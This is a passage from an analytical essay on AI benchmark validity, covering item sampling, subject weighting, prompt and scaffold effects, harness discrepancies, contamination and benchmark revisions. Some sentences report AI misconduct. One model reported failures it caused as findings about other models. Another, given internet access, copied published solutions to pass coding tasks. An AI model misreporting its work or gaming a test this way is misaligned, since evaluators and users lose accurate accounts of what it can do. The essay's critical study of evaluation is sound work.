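| Targeted | They define the space of possible tasks and pick items strategically within it | News sources with differing opinions, for a model to synthesize | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | They keep the items in a larger set that meet stated rules | Recent machine learning articles, filtered to produce literature-review questions | 46.2% | 10.8% |
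| Random | They define the space of possible tasks and draw from it at random | Informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, for a model to rewrite as academic prose | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Bean and colleagues give two figures for the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling. In their results, they report that 12.3% relied on it exclusively and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. In their recommendations, they give the total as 27.0%.

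The rest of the table fits the higher total for convenience sampling (39.3%) better than the lower one (27.0%). The last column adds up to 47.6%, so the other 52.4% of benchmarks should have combined at least two kinds of sampling. With each counted at least twice, partial uses should add up to at least 104.8 percentage points. They add up to 110.2 with the higher total but only 97.9 with the lower one. The lower total could still be right if the reviewers recorded none of the four kinds for about 3.5% of benchmarks or more. Two in five is therefore a better estimate than one in four, but it is still rough.

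A convenient set of items can be a problem because somebody chose them for another purpose. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such problems would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers. How much this matters depends on the construct. Easy arithmetic helps an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find the idea behind a solution, because it removes a distraction. An evaluator who claims to measure mathematical ability in general would also need to test harder arithmetic.

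Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws separately from each part of the task space. They add that a small, well-designed set of items can have higher construct validity than a large one. But a random sample represents only the pool it comes from. Even a perfectly random sample of passages from research papers is a poor guide to how a model would rewrite a technician's emails. Benchmark designers still need a definition of the construct to decide what belongs in the pool.

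The number of questions on each subject also matters, because it determines how much that subject counts towards the overall score. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object that a simple average over all questions favours models that are good at law. Suppose a test contained only these chemistry and law questions. Model A answers 80% of the law questions and 40% of the chemistry questions correctly, and model B answers 70% and 80%. A wins by 74% to 71% when scores are averaged over all questions, but B wins by 75% to 60% when they are averaged over the two subjects. It is hard to think of a definition of general knowledge that would justify giving law almost six times as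 much weight as chemistry.

Some reasons for choosing items have little to do with the construct. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe that authors often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier models and limit them to tasks that are easy to grade. Their own project tests models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but it makes the average score too low as an estimate of how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

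Authors can at least state their reasons, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* for a benchmark of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They chose eleven domains, including chip design, biology and trading, because they expect the strongest models to have the most impact there. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and they criticize other benchmark authors for selecting domains by share of GDP or from O*NET, a US database of occupations. Readers may disagree with these choices, but they can see that, despite what the name might suggest, a GDPx score is not an estimate of what a model can do across the whole economy.

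### What validity evidence authors provide

Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. They counted generously, since the evidence could be that the items were real programming problems or merely the authors' suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. A developer who later adopts a benchmark from the other 46.6% cannot cite any validity evidence from the original article.

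How much evidence is needed that a score reflects the intended skill depends on the kind of task. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. For these tasks, the connection between the score and the practical skill is fairly obvious. By contrast, 28.5% used only tasks their authors had constructed. In one benchmark with constructed tasks, a model reads fictional conversations and answers questions about what the participants believe. This is meant to test "theory of mind", the ability to work out other people's mental states. A model might answer correctly because it tracks beliefs or because the conversations follow a pattern, so the authors need to show which.

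Outside reviewers can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI examines published benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the results of its latest batch in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not reach a verdict on another four because it lacked information. Eight benchmarks are too few to generalize from, but anyone who wanted to justify using one of the last four would have lacked the same information.

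### Benchmarks that share a name

Without validity evidence, people tend to choose measures by name. They may then assume that measures with the same name capture the same construct (the jingle fallacy) or that measures with different names capture different constructs (the jangle fallacy). For example, scores for grit and conscientiousness correlate at .84, so they share about 71% of their variance (.84<sup>2</sup> ≈ .71). A researcher who treats grit as a separate trait may therefore be rediscovering what others already know about conscientiousness. The correlation doesn't prove that they are the same trait, since different things, such as height and arm span, can also be closely correlated.

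"Reasoning" is a common label for benchmarks, and it covers both answering school science questions and finding inconsistencies in a story. A label can also change after publication while the items stay the same. MMLU's developers wrote that it measured knowledge acquired in pretraining, the initial training of a model on large amounts of text. Sühr and colleagues report that the developers of MMLU-Pro, a later version, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", which those benchmarks' own developers had not claimed. A developer who chooses MMLU as an intelligence test relies on a description that other people added later.

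Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built BenchBrowser, a search tool for checking which items a benchmark's label covers. The user describes what they want to test in ordinary words, such as "solving puzzles". A language model writes three sample items in various formats, and the tool searches about 70,000 existing items from more than 20 benchmark suites for those closest in meaning to the samples. A language model then removes results that are plainly off topic.

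They used the tool to see how evenly benchmarks cover a capability. For 20 broad capabilities, they wrote six variants that differed in one detail, such as the programming language, and had a language model judge whether the retrieved items were relevant. It accepted 87% of the items for writing a function in Python, but only 29% for Java and 10% for Go. For writing a story, it accepted 76% for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction. These percentages cover only the items the tool retrieved, so they don't show how many items exist on each topic. A simple keyword search showed the same trends, so the search method is probably not the cause. A high score for "programming" may mostly reflect skill at Python.

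In a second experiment, Diddee and colleagues looked at whether different items for the same need rank models in the same order. They took needs for which a dedicated benchmark already exists, and tested eight models both on that benchmark and on the related items that the tool had found. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. Eight models form 28 pairs. If 21 pairs are in the same order and 7 are in opposite orders, τ is .5. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

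A ranking based on few items is unstable, so two small sets will disagree somewhat even if they measure the same thing. To allow for this, Diddee and colleagues drew random subsets of the dedicated benchmark, about as large as the retrieved set, and checked how well these reproduced the full benchmark's ranking. They averaged over 50 draws and subtracted:

Δ = τ<sub>gold</sub> − τ<sub>ret</sub>

Here τ<sub>gold</sub> is the agreement between the full dedicated benchmark and subsets of it that are the same size as the retrieved set, and τ<sub>ret</sub> is the agreement between the retrieved items and those subsets. If τ<sub>gold</sub> were .9 and τ<sub>ret</sub> only .2, for example, the small number of items could not fully explain the difference of .7.

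The difference was small for some needs and large for others, and sometimes the order of the models reversed. For Hinduism, models that ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge could rank near the bottom on items from HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Diddee and colleagues read the items behind such reversals and found three recurring causes. The format or scoring rule may differ, as it does for Hinduism. The items may operationalize the same label differently. Under "solving puzzles", for example, one item is to count coloured objects in a row, while another is a request for help from someone who has never done a crossword. Or one item may test a skill in isolation and another in context, such as writing a short function and handling a coding question in a job interview.

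These results are weaker evidence of a jingle fallacy than they look. HellaSwag's developers never offered it as a test of religious knowledge; the search gave the two benchmarks their shared label. Part of the disagreement may also come from retrieved items that don't test the need very well. Ten practitioners rated the items' relevance from 0 to 1, and needs with dedicated benchmarks averaged .58, the lowest of the five groups. Diddee and colleagues kept only needs that averaged at least .5, but a rating of .5 means only "partially relevant". Still, the experiment shows that items on the right topic can favour different models, so topic alone is a poor reason for choosing a benchmark.

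Nobody has tested for the jangle fallacy as directly, but it is reasonable to suspect it because a single factor accounts for most of the variance in ten common benchmarks. If benchmarks for "reasoning", "knowledge" and "instruction following" rank models almost identically, a developer who reports all three may be presenting one result three times.

### How developers choose what to report

Researchers had raised the problem before chatbots were common. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a method can look superior because it suits the benchmarks its field happens to use. They tested this on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks whose average score was then a standard measure of progress. They took the task scores of about 55 models and recalculated the ranking for every possible combination of tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced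 six different winners. The top three models, in order, differed in almost 60 of the 70 combinations.

Many of the 55 models were variants of the same basic design, differing in details such as how they normalize values between layers. Their scores may have been close together, and small differences between tasks would then be enough to reorder them. Rankings of more varied models may be more stable. However, developers often announce a new model when it is slightly ahead of its rivals, and the choice of benchmark matters most when scores are close.

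Dehghani and colleagues also describe how a benchmark becomes standard. Early citations attract more users, and a benchmark can suddenly become popular because an influential paper used it. A developer who reports a benchmark because everyone else does makes comparison easier, but the benchmark's popularity is not evidence of validity.

A standard set of benchmarks at least limits the developer's freedom to choose. Dehghani and colleagues found less agreement about which tests to use in research on recommender systems and on reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them. Researchers in those fields could choose benchmarks that suited their model, which the paper calls "rigging the lottery". By the same arithmetic as for the ten-item questionnaire, eight available benchmarks give 2<sup>8</sup> − 1 = 255 possible selections. A developer who sees the scores before selecting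 can look for a selection in which its model comes first. These choices are researcher degrees of freedom, and they exist even if every benchmark is valid. Dehghani and colleagues did not measure how often companies use them.

Developers of the newest models can still choose which benchmarks to report. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so each company could truthfully announce that its model was ahead.

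The model chosen for comparison also affects which claims a score can support. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation. It compared this with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. This comparison is a fair way to show that OpenAI's models have improved, but it doesn't help a customer choose between companies. OpenAI also presented the result as a gain in efficiency on "real knowledge-work tasks". To answer Flake and Fried's question, a developer making this claim would cite evidence that models with higher OSWorld 2.0 scores do better at knowledge work.

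### Agreement with older benchmarks

Comparison with other benchmarks is the easiest evidence for benchmark authors to produce. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 35.2% of articles compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Sühr and colleagues explain the weakness of comparing benchmarks with each other through an invented example, IntelliBench, whose authors claim that it measures general artificial intelligence. It consists of multiple-choice questions that are hard even for human experts, and the models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it.

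IntelliBench's agreement with older benchmarks supports the claim only if those benchmarks measure intelligence. If they don't, a high correlation is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either. All of them might reflect something else, such as the amount of computation used to train each model.

Sühr and colleagues borrow a principle from Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author, that a good test puts a theory in "grave danger" of failing. To use invented numbers, suppose the probability that IntelliBench correlates with older benchmarks is .95 if it measures intelligence and .90 if it doesn't, because nearly all benchmarks correlate. Seeing the correlation should then raise someone's confidence from 50% to only .95 / (.95 + .90), or 51%. A riskier prediction might have a probability of .60 if the claim is right and .10 if it is wrong. Seeing that prediction come true should raise their confidence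 from 50% to .60 / (.60 + .10), or 86%. For a trait with a human counterpart, Sühr and colleagues therefore want strong correlations with indicators of the human trait, not just with other machine tests with the same name.

Another risky prediction is that models with equal benchmark scores will do about equally well at work. Epoch AI could check this because it runs both its index and tests based on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, graded by hand against Epoch's standard for employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about level at the top of the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

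The index had tracked performance on the work tasks more closely a month earlier. Hong and colleagues found that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% on those tasks and also had similar index scores. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate how well the index predicts work performance in general, but they do show that equal index scores don't guarantee equal usefulness.

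One of the October tasks suggests how the two can diverge. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model can't make this mistake on a benchmark question that is already fully specified and has one correct answer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, raised a similar concern about three benchmarks built from professional tasks. They expected progress on these to go along with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole job.

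Epoch's tests also have limits. The October round had 11 tasks, all from one research organization, and a fixed list of tasks with a scoring guide is still a benchmark, though much closer to the outcome of interest. Other models may be better for other kinds of work. Kan and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but called the model bad at software engineering. Both benchmarks are presented as reflecting valuable professional work, but GDPx draws on chip design, trading and biology, while Epoch's tests draw on the daily tasks of a research group. A company choosing a model for its finance team would have more reason to consult GDPx, provided it also checked how closely the finance tasks resemble its own.

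## What was administered, and was it modified or newly made?

A score of 15 on the Hamilton depression scale is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used, because versions with 6 to 29 items share the name. How researchers present a questionnaire matters too. Flake and Fried cite evidence that differences in item order limit how far personality results generalize, and that the number of answer options affects how much answers vary. A benchmark's name specifies even less. It usually identifies the questions and correct answers, but evaluators still choose the text around each question, the software, and how long the model may work.

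### What a second evaluator needs to know

Answering Flake and Fried's third question for a benchmark requires at least ten details, any of which can differ between two runs with the same benchmark name.

| Detail | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Dataset version and subset | The original or a corrected release; all the items or a sample |
| Prompt wording | The instructions, and whether the options carry letters or digits |
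| Worked examples | None or several, and which ones |
| Answer format | A single letter, or an explanation that ends in one |
| Harness | The software, its version and the code library that runs the model |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness enters the choice of each word |
| Tools | A calculator, a command line or access to the web |
| Reasoning budget | The maximum length of the output, or a time limit |
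| Number of attempts | One run, or the average of 64 |
| Model version | A dated release, or only a product name |

Developers can state most of this in a few lines. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers tested their family of language models on MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU. They put five worked examples in the prompt and told the model to think step by step and finish with "The answer is (X)". The model could write up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) and always chose the most probable next one. The report also lists the patterns the developers' software used to find the final letter, and discloses that they removed every "N/A" option. Removing those options modified the test, so it belongs under the fifth question.

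*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) used all 12,032 MMLU-Pro items with a plainer template that contained the question, the lettered choices and the word "Answer". Both teams can say they used MMLU-Pro, but comparing scores from the two setups would mix the difference between the models with the difference between the prompts.

Tools raise a similar problem. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator because arithmetic could interfere with the reasoning they wanted to test. Bean and colleagues would make the calculator part of the benchmark, so that every evaluator provides one.

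Even a complete description rarely lets a second evaluator repeat a test exactly. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most companies that offer models over the internet, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, don't let users set the random seed, the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. The second evaluator can therefore check only whether the results fall in the same range.

Developers often compare scores from different procedures anyway. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In eight, the developers reran the comparison models under one setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Developers can't run every rival model, so copying is sometimes the only option, but readers then need to know which scores were copied.

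### Prompts, randomness and hardware

By 2024, several teams had shown that prompt formatting and the order of the answer options can change a model's score. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested whether such changes also alter how models rank. Twelve open-weight models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice items from four benchmarks under 26 configurations. The configurations, all of which appear in published evaluations, differed in option order, prompt format and scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration. Four models came first under at least one configuration, although two of them did so only once and by three items or fewer.

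The option labels had the clearest effect on which model won, even though knowing an answer doesn't depend on whether it is labeled B or 2. With letters, gemma4-31b won under all six option orders, but when the same options were labeled with digits, qwen3-14b won under all six. qwen3-14b led by a median of 98.5 items across the eight configurations it won, so a few lucky answers can't explain the change.

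Parupudi's other figures need more caution. Two of the 26 configurations scored models by the probability they gave each option instead of by their written answer, and these two account for much of the spread. Parupudi also did not separate wrong answers from answers the software couldn't parse. Items whose result changed under at least one configuration account for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbouring models. That share would be high in any case, because few items keep the same result across all 26 configurations. Neighbouring models shared only 72 to 336 such items out of 3,679, too few to account for much of any gap. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and the effects may be smaller in the largest ones.

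In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying settings that usually go unnoticed. The 2024 AIME contest has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

| Setting | What the team varied | Largest change, in percentage points |
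|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 runs of each model | 15 |
| Temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of each token) | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 |
| Top-p (how many of the less probable tokens stay available) | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 |
| Harness | Two harnesses, three runs each | 4.5 |

The harness difference may be noise. It appeared in one of two models, and three runs on 30 problems leave an uncertainty of several points. Randomness between runs is easier to reduce. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% over ten runs on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Averaging *n* independent runs divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so the ten-run average has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on 30 other problems.

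The developers of the models in this comparison had evaluated them in different ways, averaging between 1 and 64 runs, setting the temperature between 0 and 0.7, and capping the output at between 3,000 and 32,768 tokens. When Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models under one procedure, several reported improvements disappeared. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported strong gains over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the model they started from. In the rerun, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 28.7% for the original. DeepScaleR, also built from the original, kept its lead with 37.0%.

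Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model instead of using one for all. With a shared temperature, evaluators compare models under identical conditions, as in a standardized exam, while with separate temperatures they compare each model at its best, which is closer to what a careful user would get. Both choices are defensible, but they measure different things, so evaluators have to report which one they used.

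The choice of items also affects scores and rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 1,000-item test sets under four sampling schemes, with 100 simulations. The different mixes of subject areas changed scores and reversed the order of some pairs of models, even where the broad ranking held. In Parupudi's data, cutting the pool to 100 random items raised the number of models that could come first from four to an average of 5.1.

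### Agents and their scaffolds

In many newer benchmarks, the model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and revising its work over many steps. The software that supplies the agent's tools and manages those steps is called a scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix faults and add features in real software projects. The model scored 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the improvements of 2 to 4 points that papers commonly present as meaningful.

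*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a simple warning for such cases. A benchmark result gets a flag if

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05

where the scores belong to the same model under different setups. On a percentage scale, the limit is 5 points, so the two Opus 4.5 results would get a flag.

Other comparisons show gaps of similar size. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in a minimal scaffold and 63.7% in its developer's, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% and 72.7%. These scores come from different sources, so more than the scaffold may have differed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test that changed only the scaffold and moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15.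 But repeating a run could move the score by two tasks, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The effect depends heavily on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. Reliability was 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but that whole interval lies below the one for CORE-Bench Hard, which starts at 0.631.

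*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that scaffolds may matter little. It reports results for three open-weight models, each run in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of the revised benchmark. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points across scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, models 2.7%, and scaffolds 0.3%. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every scaffold, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%, a spread about as large as the gap between it and Kimi K3 in the same minimal scaffold.

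Time limits and internet access also affect the result. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit 78 times and still passed 65 of those tasks, so 13 of its roughly 33 failures came in runs that reached it. On the unrevised benchmark, one model with internet access copied published solutions for 351 of the tasks it solved. When the evaluators blocked the site with those solutions, the model solved only 237 of the 351.

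Whether an evaluator should average over scaffolds depends on the construct being measured. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using several scaffolds to support a claim about the model itself. A company that plans to use one model in one scaffold can test just that combination, provided it doesn't attribute the result to the model alone.

### How harnesses differ in practice

In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 open-source evaluation harnesses and 16,560 problem reports, requests and questions from their users. Nearly all the harnesses can run a fixed dataset through a model, but fewer than a third support agents that work over several steps. Only 12 offer a container image, a packaged copy of the software with everything it depends on. Without one, two people who install the same harness a year apart may run different code.

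In one case, Llama-2-7B scored 61.5% on TriviaQA when the same harness ran it with one code library and 7.0% with another. The two libraries split text into tokens and generated answers differently. A score of 7% looks suspicious, but a discrepancy of three points would probably go unnoticed. Users of two popular harnesses also got different MMLU scores for the same model because the harnesses had different prompts and scoring logic. Rules for finding the answer in the output differ too. In *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) found that two such rules could give results 42 percentage points apart on identical outputs.

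Zhao and colleagues' examples come from individual users, so they don't show how often harnesses disagree. The team's counts measure how many problems people reported, not how far scores were off. About a fifth of the reports concerned missing or outdated documentation, so an evaluator who wants to disclose every setting may not know what the harness did by default. Comparing results is also laborious because the main harnesses save them in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a shared format that records the settings along with each score.

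### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

MMLU covered dozens of subjects and offered four options for each question. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes three main changes. Its developers removed questions they considered trivial or noisy, added questions that demand more reasoning, and increased the number of options to ten. The new version covers 14 subjects. The LFM2 developers then removed the "N/A" options for their own run, so at least two versions of MMLU-Pro are in use.

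The extra options alone change what a score means. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random among *m* options on the rest, its expected score is

S = k + (1 − k) / m

A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. The score drops only because fewer guesses are correct, which makes the new version a better instrument. The new version is also less sensitive to prompt wording. Across 24 prompt styles, its scores varied by about 2%, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU.

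The new questions, however, seem to have shifted the construct from knowledge towards reasoning. Models did better on MMLU-Pro when they reasoned step by step before answering, but not on MMLU. Its developers take this as a sign that MMLU-Pro's questions require more complex reasoning. If they are right, a model can now fail a question through poor reasoning even when it can recall the relevant facts.

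Separate scores for the questions kept from MMLU and the questions added later would show how much of the difference comes from each. Bean and colleagues similarly ask authors who adapt a benchmark to compare results on the old and new versions and explain how each change affects validity. Until someone does this for MMLU-Pro, it is safer to treat it as a new measure that needs its own validity evidence. Its developers also recommend it as "more discriminative", meaning that it spreads models further apart, which helps with ranking but can happen even if the test measures something else.

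### Repairing a benchmark without changing its construct

Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro with a different aim, which was to keep the construct and remove faults in the instrument. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89. The most common fault in the task descriptions was that a hidden test checked for something the instructions never mentioned. In one task, the test expected the name "Sample", but an agent that followed the instructions would report "Sample.app". The old score therefore partly measured luck in guessing unstated requirements. Every agent configuration had failed 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions the team later repaired, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

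The team repaired instructions but didn't rewrite tests to match them, because a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. For each repaired instruction from the main review, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution wrote a program from the new text alone. The team kept the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests.

Many of these modifications came after data collection. One of the two main audits looked for faults by examining failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. This method can find only faults that make scores too low, and it may favour the models whose failures the team examined. Claude Opus 5 later came first with 99.4%. The bias is probably small, because the other audit looked for tasks that were too easy to pass and the engineers' blind check limits the risk. Dan and colleagues warn against reading small differences between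 the top systems as differences in capability.

Another team released SWE-Bench Pro Verified, for which it refined 102 tasks. SWE-Bench Pro now has at least three versions, so anyone reporting a score should state which one they used.

### Should researchers reuse a benchmark or write a new one?

Flake and Fried's sixth question concerns ad hoc measures, which are common in psychology. Bean and colleagues' review can't show how common they are among benchmarks, because it covers only articles that introduce a benchmark or substantially change one. To find out, someone would have to sample articles that test models for another purpose and count the tests made just for those articles.

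The two teams also give opposite advice. Flake and Fried favour using an existing measure exactly as published, because its developers have already settled the wording, response format and scoring, which leaves researchers fewer choices to exploit or get wrong. Bean and colleagues prefer newly written items, because reused items give authors less control over validity and are more likely to be in the models' training data. Even so, 42.6% of the benchmarks in their review took items from other benchmarks, and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources.

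Flake and Fried's argument is weaker for benchmarks than for questionnaires. It depends on the existing measure having validity evidence, which almost half of the reviewed benchmark articles did not present. It also depends on reuse determining most of the choices, but the experiments with prompts and scaffolds show that naming a benchmark leaves most of them open. A mathematics benchmark also has correct answers that a model can memorize, unlike a depression questionnaire.

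### How contamination works and how researchers detect it

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the web, which may include a benchmark's files. Items also appear in blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions. Question-and-answer datasets used for later training can contain them too, and some developers deliberately include test items to raise their models' scores, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026).

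A paraphrase or translation of a test item can give away the same solution as an exact copy, so deleting exact copies from the training data doesn't solve the problem of contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) therefore separates exact copies from items with the same meaning, and adds a category for training data that comes from the same source as the test. This category is broader than the usual definition of contamination, because some benchmarks come with a training portion that developers are free to use.

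A model trained on a test item doesn't necessarily benefit from it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers planted test items in training data. Larger models gained more from the planted items, as did models trained on them more times. The researchers controlled the exposure, so this is strong evidence that it caused the gains. However, the largest model size given in the summary is 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

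Researchers with access to the training data can search it for test items, but a search for matching text misses paraphrases. Outsiders must rely on the model's behaviour. They can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice item and ask the model to supply it, which is hard to do without having seen the item. They can also check whether the model reproduces an item word for word, or compare its scores on original and reworded items. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. Passing one such check is only weak evidence that a model never saw the test.

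### How much contamination changes results

Two studies from autumn 2026 reach different conclusions about rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models' scores on original and paraphrased items. It treated contamination as a failure of measurement invariance, the property that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores regardless of group. A model that has seen the items scores higher than an equally able model that hasn't.

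The researchers split this advantage into a part that all models share and a part that differs between them. If contamination adds 8 points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but it may change if one model gains 8 points and another gains 1. They found that the shared part was larger, so scores were too high but rankings mostly held. They calibrated the method using 74 models fine-tuned under known conditions, including some trained on the test itself and some trained only on legitimate data.

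*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, which have had only pretraining, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Researchers often start from base models because they believe these models are uncontaminated. When the team gave no credit for leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

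The two corrections err in opposite directions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right: all 20 leaked items and 60 of the other 80. Giving no credit for leaked items lowers its score to 60. But the model solved 75% of the items it hadn't seen, so it would probably have solved about 15 of the leaked ones anyway, and a fair estimate is 75. Paraphrasing can correct too little, because a model that has memorized an item may still recognize it when it's reworded. Contamination probably reorders leaderboards more often than the paraphrase study suggests and less often than the zero-credit method does. The models also differ, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* argues that the problem had worsened sharply in the month before it was written.

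Scores can become inflated even if no item leaks. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that happen to suit it. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a pattern that could be explained by either leaked items or this selection of techniques. LIMR, a model with further training in mathematics, scored 30.7% on the 2024 AIME, while the model it started from scored 20.7%. On the 2025 AIME, LIMR scored 7.8% and the starting model scored 8.7%. Comparing gains is more informative here than comparing scores, because the 2025 problems were harder for almost every model. However, a score of 8.7% is fewer than three problems out of 30, so the 2025 contest may have been too hard to show a modest real gain.

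Benchmark authors could compromise between the two pieces of advice by following the AIME, whose setters keep the format and write new problems every year. They could keep a definition, a prompt and a scoring rule that others have tested, and replace only the items. They would have to show that the new items are about as difficult as the old ones. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a model scored lower because the new items were harder or because it had memorized answers to the old ones.

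### Validity evidence for a new benchmark

A new benchmark has no record of earlier use, but its developers can test it before release, first by checking that each item is solvable and that the scoring works. Dan and colleagues confirmed that, in their revised benchmark, the reference solution passes every task and an empty solution fails every task. Developers can also give the items to people, and 32.4% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with human performance. This comparison can expose ambiguous questions, although a task that is hard for people may be easy for a model for unrelated reasons.

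Wrong answers are another source of evidence. Most failures on a valid reasoning benchmark should be failures of reasoning, so if models mostly fail because they put the answer in the wrong format, the score partly measures formatting. Bean and colleagues suggest testing skills like formatting separately and letting models retry when only the format is wrong. Authors can also vary the prompt, as MMLU-Pro did, and write a second version of each item to check later models for memorization.

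Correlations with older benchmarks are weak evidence, and they are even weaker if the older items have leaked, because a model's score may then reflect memorization. Predicting performance on a practical task that none of the models has seen avoids this problem.

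## How were answers turned into a score?

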